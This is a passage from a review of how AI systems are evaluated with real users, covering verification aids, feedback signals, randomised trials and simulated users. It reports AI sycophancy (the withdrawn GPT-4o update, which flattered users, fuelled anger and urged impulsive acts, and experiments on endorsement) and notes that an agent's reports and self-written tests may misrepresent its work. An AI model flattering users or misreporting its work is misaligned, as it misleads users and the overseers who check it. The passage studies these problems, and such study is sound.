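Giving people more information does not reliably change what they do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit AI-written drafts, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations. With PaperTrail, average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, and participants found PaperTrail less usable than the citations. But the similarity between the original and edited drafts, where 1 means no edits, hardly changed (0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail). This measure counts words, so a 300-word draft would still score about 0.96 if someone added a vital sentence of a dozen words. The scores show that people did not rewrite more with PaperTrail, but they cannot show whether people fixed the faults that mattered.

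Citations can help users or mislead them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment in which verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Biswas and Lin cite other work in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. They also found that 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

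The evidence on warnings is mixed too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective, but a randomised trial is titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on showing people how uncertain a model was. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the uncertainty of relations between statements led them to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

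These studies weaken the case for leaving users to check outputs without help, and for adding warnings or more detail to the screen. They are weaker evidence against aids that speed up checking, such as GP-TSM. No display can replace the knowledge a user needs to judge an output. A patient who doesn't know whether two antibiotics are related, for example, should ask a pharmacist.

### The proposal to NIST

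If checking an output depends so much on the interface, regulators could set requirements for interfaces. In their 2024 comment, Doshi-Velez and Glassman proposed that NIST do this separately for each common type of use. For example, a system that answers questions might have to link to its sources, one that summarizes might have to offer a quick view of what it omitted, and one that generates ideas might have to show valid ideas it left out. NIST would first identify the common uses and the information that helps people check outputs in each. Researchers would then develop ways of presenting that information that people actually use, and the results would become requirements or recommended practice.

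A requirement written too early could be easy to meet and do little good. A company could satisfy a rule on citations with links that don't support its claims, or a rule on omissions with a list that nobody reads. A better requirement might set a result, such as typical users catching a stated share of planted omissions within two minutes. There is still too little evidence to choose a figure for ideas and missing voices.

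### Checking a day's work by an agent

The comment's three examples don't include agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to go through 400 patients' records and list those who should not receive a new drug. A day later, it returns a list of 30 names and a report. The agent has made hundreds of choices, most of which appear in neither the list nor the report. If 200 of those choices mattered and each had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among them is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

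Reading the 30 names carefully would reveal patients who don't belong on the list. The more dangerous mistake is leaving out patients who do belong, and they would be among the other 370. If the agent missed five patients, a random sample of 20 from the 370 has only a 24% chance of including any of them. Searching all 370 records for words such as "rash" and "reaction" would probably find more of them, and a program can do that in seconds.

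Checking early also helps, because a wrong choice at the start can spoil all the work that follows. The agent might have planned to look only at the allergy field, which is empty for the patient with the rash. If the plan has a 10% chance of containing such a mistake, a ten-minute review catches 80% of them, and each one caught saves eight hours of rework, then the review saves an average of 38 minutes of rework. A reviewer who waits for the final list has to work out the mistake from its effects, after the day's work is done.

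The agent's report also needs checking, so a reviewer should compare it with the log of files the agent opened and searches it ran. For software, she can also run tests. If the agent wrote the tests, they may reflect the agent's own misunderstanding of the task, so someone else should write at least some of them. Glassman and colleagues warn that programmers may accept generated code after a quick glance because it looks plausible. This is more tempting when there is a day's worth of code to review.

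Errors can also be harder to undo when an agent can act as well as write. A clinician can ignore a bad summary, but she can't recall 370 letters telling patients that the drug is safe for them. The hospital should therefore let the agent prepare drafts but require someone's approval before it sends anything.

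## Inferring what users want from their reactions

When a clinician approves an agent's draft letter unchanged, the hospital's log records her approval but not her reason. She may have checked the letter carefully, or she may have rushed because she had 40 more to review. Operators of systems already in use have the same problem on a larger scale, because they collect thousands of ratings, choices, edits and return visits but still have to infer what users wanted.

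| Reaction | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer at that moment | The answer agreed with the user's opinion, or hid a mistake well |
| Choosing between two answers | Which one the user liked better | Length or order, and both answers may be inadequate |
| Accepting an answer unchanged | The user saw nothing worth changing | No time to check |
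| Editing an answer | What the user noticed and cared enough to fix | A change of plan, or a habit of rewording everything |
| Coming back another day | The user expects to gain something | Habit, an employer's rule or the lack of an alternative |

Edits are often the most informative because they show what the user thought was wrong. But none of these reactions would alert the hospital to an omission like the missing rash.

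### Who leaves a rating

Most people never rate an answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's 10,000 users are satisfied, but only 1% of the satisfied and 5% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The operator receives 90 good ratings from the 9,000 satisfied users and 50 bad ones from the other 1,000, so observed satisfaction is 90 / 140, or 64%. With a million users, it would have 14,000 ratings and the same 64%. In general,

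observed odds = true odds × (rating rate of the satisfied / rating rate of the dissatisfied)

Here the true odds are 9 to 1, and multiplying by 1/5 gives 1.8 to 1.

If the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings stay the same, observed satisfaction moves in the same direction as true satisfaction. A rise in true satisfaction from 90% to 95% would raise observed satisfaction from 64% to 79%. But the rates can also change. If a new version is so pleasant that only 2% of dissatisfied users complain, observed satisfaction rises to 82% even though true satisfaction is still 90%.

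Asking a random sample of users is better than waiting for volunteers, though some people won't answer. If 700 of 1,000 users reply and 630 of them are satisfied, the share of all 1,000 who are satisfied could be from 63% to 93%, depending on the 300 who didn't reply. Reminders that bring in more replies narrow this range.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a complete record of users' behaviour would not be enough to determine what they want. Suppose a user sees two answers to every question and always accepts the shorter one. She may like brevity, or she may want the detail in the longer answer but lack the time to check it. Observing more choices of the same kind would not help, because both explanations would fit them equally well. The operator should shorten its answers if she likes brevity, but if she lacks time, it should keep the detail and make it easier to check.

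Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. The reward function R scores how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and limits. If π stands for her behaviour, a planner and a reward function fit it when

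p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits, as scientists often do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. By this measure, three absurd accounts of the user are about as simple as any:

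- She wants nothing at all and takes the shorter answer by reflex.
- She wants exactly what she does, whatever that is, and never makes a mistake.
- She hates shorter answers and always does what she hates most.

Any pair that fits already contains enough information to produce her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into one of these accounts, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair. The true pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her and when, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They also point out that reversing both parts of the true pair, so that she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity even to tell what she wants from what she wants to avoid.

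### Conflicting and unformed preferences

People also make choices they would reject on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone will take the bowl away. In their model, a user's impulsive self sometimes moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

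The model concerns feeds of posts and videos, but a chatbot that ends every reply with a tempting question could have a similar effect. Suppose a user benefits from five replies on average. Each of these is worth 1.5 units to her, and the time she spends reading any reply is worth 1 unit. If she stops when she is done, she gains 5 × 0.5, or 2.5 units. But suppose that after each reply there is a chance p that she continues on impulse, even if she is done. She then reads an average of p / (1 − p) extra replies that are worth nothing to her.

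With p at two-thirds, she reads two extra replies, so her conversations lengthen from five replies to seven and her gain falls to 0.5. If the chatbot had instead become useful for seven replies, her conversations would also average seven, but she would gain 3.5. An operator that measures only length would see the same improvement in both cases. If p rises to three-quarters, she reads eight replies and loses 0.5. If she foresees this loss, she stops visiting, so the model can explain why some heavy users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little additional data could help a platform tell which kind of engagement it is increasing.

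Some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. A user who has never thought about how formal her emails should be may form a view by comparing two drafts, much as graders revise their criteria while grading. A different pair of drafts might have led her to a different view. An operator can check for this by varying the order and the alternatives. If the user's choice keeps reversing, she may have no settled preference.

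### What modest assumptions recover

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they couldn't get from behaviour alone. An operator can use such assumptions too, for example that hardly anyone consistently picks what they hate most, and that people's choices are usually closer to what they want when they have time and can see what they are getting.

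If that is right about time, observing a user in varied situations can show why she chooses shorter answers. Suppose a user who likes brevity takes the shorter answer 95% of the time, hurried or not, while a user who lacks time takes it 95% of the time when hurried but only 30% of the time when she isn't. Hurried choices are equally likely under both explanations, so they don't help distinguish them. An unhurried choice of the longer answer is 0.70 / 0.05, or 14, times as likely under the time explanation as under the brevity explanation. Three such choices, if independent, are 14³, or about 2,700, times as likely.

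The operator could also ask the user what she wants. Her answer might be inaccurate, but it would have different weaknesses from her clicks. A harder case is a user with plenty of time who chooses the answer that flatters her and says she prefers it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

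Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

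OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train the update. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The user trial also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it was a poor independent check because it partly measured the reactions that training had encouraged.

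By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over poor behaviour even when user trials look good. In some cases, it would also let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI's account gives no figures from the tests or the trial, so outsiders can't judge how much users liked the update.

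### Do people prefer flattery?

Later experiments suggest that people often have a modest preference for answers that endorse their behavior. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those given the endorsing chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower with endorsing answers. Across all three experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of this preference may have been a dislike of disapproval.

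In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers found no change in the time people spent with others.

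More flattery than usual does not seem to please people more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. With ordinary instructions, 62% of a chatbot's arguments supported what the person was already inclined to do. People rated a version that increased this to 77% slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales.

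Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. Participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the default chatbot, and they rated two sycophantic versions no higher than the default. But in a benchmark test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

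These results are consistent if people like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the experiment compared the usual level of agreement with a much lower one. The subject may matter too, since someone describing a quarrel probably wants more support than someone choosing an investment. Obvious praise can also annoy people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users in online discussions considered ChatGPT's flattery irritating.

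The effects on people's decisions are mixed. In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, advice from an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected chatbot advice to push such people further apart. The advice also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had no clear effect on how far apart the choices were. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some bias and allow for it.

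*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden numerical rule. Only 5.9% of those using a default chatbot discovered it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule. The chatbot tended to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess, so people seldom saw one that would have corrected it. Satisfaction is a poor guide to such effects. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of people's finished emails, even though their opinions of the chatbots differed.

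### Gathering better evidence

An operator learns most from combining signals that are misleading for different reasons. Thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits could all improve when a chatbot flatters people, so agreement among them adds little information. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records could also survey a random sample of clinicians, compare some summaries with the full record, and ask experienced staff for their impressions. If the staff are uneasy about a version that gets excellent ratings, the hospital should find out why before more people use it.

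It also helps to ask users again once they know the outcome. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. Conversations that might have distorted users' beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions, had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and many of these users expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, probably because most hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

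A later rating therefore helps only if the user has discovered the problem. The hospital could ask clinicians after a month whether they had found anything missing from a summary, and separately search the patients' records for reactions to new drugs. It should choose in advance whom to ask, or it will hear mainly from people with complaints. It should also ask about the summary rather than the patient's recovery, because a patient can do badly after a good summary.

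Users' ratings also leave out the other people an answer affects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, who did not rate the chatbot. After disapproving answers, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. Sharma and colleagues likewise found conversations in which Claude labelled people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic".

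Patients are in the same position when clinicians rate summaries. Suppose a system saves 100 clinicians five minutes each, about eight hours in all, but one summary omits a drug reaction, which puts the patient in hospital for three days. All 100 clinicians may be satisfied, even the one who used that summary, if they never hear what happened. The hospital will count those three days only if it records harm to patients separately and traces it back to the summaries.

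## Measuring whether people do better with the system

A hospital could trace every harm caused by a summary and still not know whether the system is worth having, because clinicians also missed drug reactions when they read the records themselves. The hospital needs to know how the same work would have gone without the system. A randomised trial estimates this by randomly assigning who works with the system, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

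### Choices in designing a trial

The comparison group should work as people would if the hospital didn't buy the system. Clinicians in that group should read the record with the search tools they already have, because taking those tools away would make the system look better than it is. Comparing the system with a plain chatbot shows only whether the system's special design adds anything.

Researchers can study people using the system on assigned tasks, which have known answers and can't hurt a patient, or on real tasks, which have the deadlines and missing information of actual use. An artificial format can also distort a test of the model alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the chatbot had to choose a letter from A to D and couldn't ask questions.

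The outcome should be close to what the hospital cares about, but serious harm is often rare. Suppose clinicians overlook a recorded drug reaction in a share p₁ of the relevant cases without the system and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 cases per group, and a fall from 1% to 0.7% takes about 14,700. Detecting a saving of two minutes per record would take only about 390 if the times have a standard deviation of ten minutes, so it is tempting to measure time and leave out harm.

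The hospital also has to decide whether to assign patients or clinicians to use of the system. Assigning clinicians takes more patients, because one clinician's decisions resemble one another. With 50 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02 between the outcomes of the same clinician's patients, the number needed about doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). If the hospital assigns patients, each clinician works both with and without the system, and using it may change how she reads the records of patients assigned to care without it.

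Such changes build up over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 trials had addressed them. Suppose that three months into a trial, clinicians who have never used the system find 70% of drug reactions, those using it for the first time find 80%, and those who have used it throughout find 74%. Wang and Baiocchi would call the 10-point gain on first use the immediate effect, the 6-point loss with continued use the habituation effect, and the resulting 4-point gain the global effect. If the system fails for a day and its regular users find 65% without it, the skilling effect is a loss of 5 points compared with colleagues who never had it.

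Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating all four effects by giving some people the system throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates. A trial of a few hours can measure only the immediate effect.

Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same, but a hosted model may change during the trial. The hospital can ask the supplier to keep one version available until the trial ends. Otherwise, it should record which version produced each summary and keep both groups running throughout, so that each version has a comparison group from the same weeks. If the old version saved two minutes per record and its replacement saves six, an overall average of four minutes would be wrong for both versions.

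### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice for up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

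People using a chatbot chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. They were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if 33% of chatbot users named one, about 46% of the control group did. The models were far better at naming relevant conditions when tested without users.

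| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the written scenario and the model's side of the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the person's answer. Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first drop. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary facts, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very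 similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The later drop occurred because people chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

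The participants were not ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain. The gap is also much smaller for the level of care, since the models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far stronger. But a stronger model still has to get the symptoms from the user, who then has to act on its reply.

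### When the system asks the questions

Doctors are responsible for getting the facts from their patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. Benchmarks usually begin with the history already written, so they don't test history-taking.

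Chatbots can do some of the work of drawing out information from users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people recruited through the Fitbit app to five versions of an agent that suggests possible diagnoses. One version let the user lead, while the other four sought more information through follow-up questions or a longer conversation. The researchers counted the agent as correct if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The four versions that sought more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Standard questions from medical training worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

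This is good evidence that a system can reduce the harm from incomplete descriptions. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's suggestions, not what people did after reading them, so the trial doesn't show whether people would choose better among those suggestions than Bean's participants did.

### Newer trials with people

Results varied by task in recent trials where people made the final decision with a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, while none of the others were.

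*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a pilot trial in which student teams with a model were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. In three of 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. These teams often stopped to read its output, talked to each other less and deferred to it. Such pauses are probably less of a problem for a student working alone on a written case than for a trauma team.

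The average result also depends on how often the model is wrong during the trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions without being told that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some of them. This design measures over-reliance well, but the share of wrong answers in such a trial may differ from the share in ordinary use. Suppose a model raises physicians' accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. If half the model's answers in a trial are wrong, the average gain is 2.5 points. The model in this study was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for selection, and at that rate the average gain would be about 19 points. A trial that includes planted errors should therefore report the effects of right and wrong answers separately.

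### A field study of real appointments

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied people preparing for their own medical appointments. The system it tested, offered in the Google Health app, asks about the visit, explains what to expect and builds a list of questions for the clinician. The control group used a chatbot with the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly any instructions. The main analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults.

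Afterwards, 73.8% of the patients who used the special system felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group. 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1% of the control group. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design also found the system's preparation comprehensive more often than the control group's (67.2% compared with 50.6%). But their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, so neither set of ratings could have replaced the other.

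Many people dropped out. Of the 5,960 people assigned to a group, 1,656 started a conversation. The survey on preparedness covers 460 of the 866 conversations, about 53% for the special system and 56% for the control group. Depending on how nonrespondents would have answered, the share who felt prepared could be anywhere from 39% to 86% with the special system and from 32% to 76% in the control group. The similar response rates make a complete reversal unlikely, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

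The study shows that a structured chatbot can make people feel readier for their appointments than a plain one does. But only 95 conversations had a follow-up response two weeks later, and the study did not measure health, so it doesn't show that the appointments went better. It also doesn't show how either chatbot compares with pen and paper.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge whether a system helps them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR reports that the programmers overestimated the speedup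 from AI by 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR no longer treats the slowdown as current. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because programmers' reliance on AI affected who took part and which tasks they included. Some would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

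A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants withhold even a few tasks from it. One programmer described avoiding tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose someone has one such task and nine others that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 with it. AI cuts the total by about half, from 38 hours to 19.1. If the programmer withholds the long task, the trial covers only the other nine, which AI cuts from 18 hours to 17.1, and the measured saving is 5%.

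METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks, or assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop people from picking tasks, but the keenest AI users might refuse to join. Measuring time spent is also difficult, because programmers often do something else while an agent works.

The averages also don't show differences between tasks and people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. The programmers could therefore predict, to some extent, where AI would help.

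### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in their work's value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

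Gains in speed and gains in value can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because people take on different tasks when AI reduces the time those tasks take. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains in value and gains on new tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time a researcher needs for a report from ten hours to eight. She also spends an hour making an interactive dashboard, which would have taken 20 hours without AI but is worth only as much to her as two hours of her old work. She is 1.25 times as fast on the report and 30 / 9, or 3.3, times as fast on everything she now does, but the value of her work per hour has risen by a factor of only 12 / 9, or 1.33.

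Estimates from usage logs have the same difficulty. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of programming sessions from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This method is much cheaper than a trial, but the staff might never have done some of those tasks without AI.

### Separating the person from the model

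Two hospitals could see the same average gain for different reasons. One might have a strong model, while the other has staff who are good at using a weak one. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, developed a way to tell these apart, using 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first worked alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In simplified form, the model is

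P(right alone) = σ(θ − b)

P(right with AI) = σ(κ + m − b)

where b is the question's difficulty, θ is the person's ability alone, κ is the person's ability to work with AI, and m is the boost from the AI model. As before, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose two colleagues both have a θ of 0.5, so each has a 50% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0.5. With a boost of 1.1, a colleague whose κ is 0.5 has a 75% chance, while one whose κ is −0.3 has only 57%. Their unaided work would give no hint of this difference.

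People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. The correlation between people's ability alone (θ) and their ability with AI (κ) was at most 0.64, so the best people alone were often but not always the best with AI. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what the AI knew tended to have a higher κ, but they were no better at working alone.

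These gains may require conversation. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same approach to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

It is not obvious why these participants gained from a conversation with GPT-4o when Bean's did not. The multiple-choice format may have helped, because people could compare the AI's suggestion with a short list of answers, whereas Bean's participants had to name conditions themselves. But Bean's participants also chose the level of care from a list, and the chatbots didn't help them with that either.

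A hospital would have a reason to train staff if κ varied widely, and a reason to try another model if m were small. To estimate κ and m, the hospital needs each person to do several tasks with the system and several without it.

### Evaluating against real-world utility

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that changes in what people can do should replace the quality of outputs as the main object of evaluation. They define the utility of a system as

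U = C(after) − C(before)

where C is a list of measurements of a person's capability, such as the quality of decisions, retention and safety. They keep the measurements separate for each kind of user, goal and setting, because a single score can hide a loss behind a gain.

Twenty-eight cases in education, healthcare, software and law support the argument. In some, a convenient measure had replaced the real goal. For example, nearly 40% of the programs from one code-writing system had security flaws, even though such systems score well on tests of whether code works. In others, the evaluation was too short to show whether students could still do the work without help, or an average hid poor results for one group.

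Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their alternative with an imaginary company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The supplier reports a benchmark score of 89% and says that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. Before deploying the assistant, the company would identify everyone affected, including junior engineers, security staff and the software's users. It would then decide which capabilities matter to each group, work out how the assistant might change those capabilities, and measure the changes over time.

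The argument for measuring people's results is strong, but the 28 cases can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because all of them illustrate failures. Several involve systems that aren't generative AI, such as a hospital's sepsis alert and a tool for predicting reoffending. The only support for the framework itself is the imaginary example.

Subtracting a user's score before she had the system from her score afterward can also give the wrong answer. If a junior doctor's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% over six months with the system, its utility to her seems to be 15 points. But if similar doctors without the system reach 72%, it probably accounts for only 3 of those points. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow comparing the user's performance with the system to her unaided performance on the same date. This removes the effect of ordinary experience, but if the system has weakened her skills,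 her unaided score will be lower and the system will look more useful. Using a comparison group that never had the system avoids both errors.

### Simulated users as a cheaper substitute

Because trials are slow and expensive, researchers often use a language model to simulate the user. Bean and colleagues tested this by replacing their participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the results for people. They also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

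The simulation's higher scores matter more because it was also a poor guide to which scenarios people found difficult. Its results were only weakly related to people's for the level of care, and unrelated for naming conditions. Exam questions on the same topics were no better as a guide. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

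*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users on a much larger scale. Its 809 measures, drawn from existing benchmarks and expert advice, describe how an assistant ought to behave, such as guiding a student's reasoning instead of just completing the task. Language models playing teenagers and adults held 48,540 conversations with ten leading models, six for each measure and model, and a model judge graded them. The assistants showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In the conversations that experts reviewed, the judge's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict 83.3% of the time.

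ImpactBench measures what assistants do, not what happens to people. It relies on earlier research to link each behaviour to learning or wellbeing, but a real student might ignore good guidance or learn despite bad guidance. The simulated users also put pressure on the assistants, so the 53.1% does not estimate how often ordinary conversations avoid harm.

Simulated users are still useful for finding faults cheaply. If an assistant tells a simulated patient with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room, its developers can fix that fault before a real patient asks. A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence than one that does, because real users may leave out a symptom that the simulated patient mentioned.

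### From an average effect to one output

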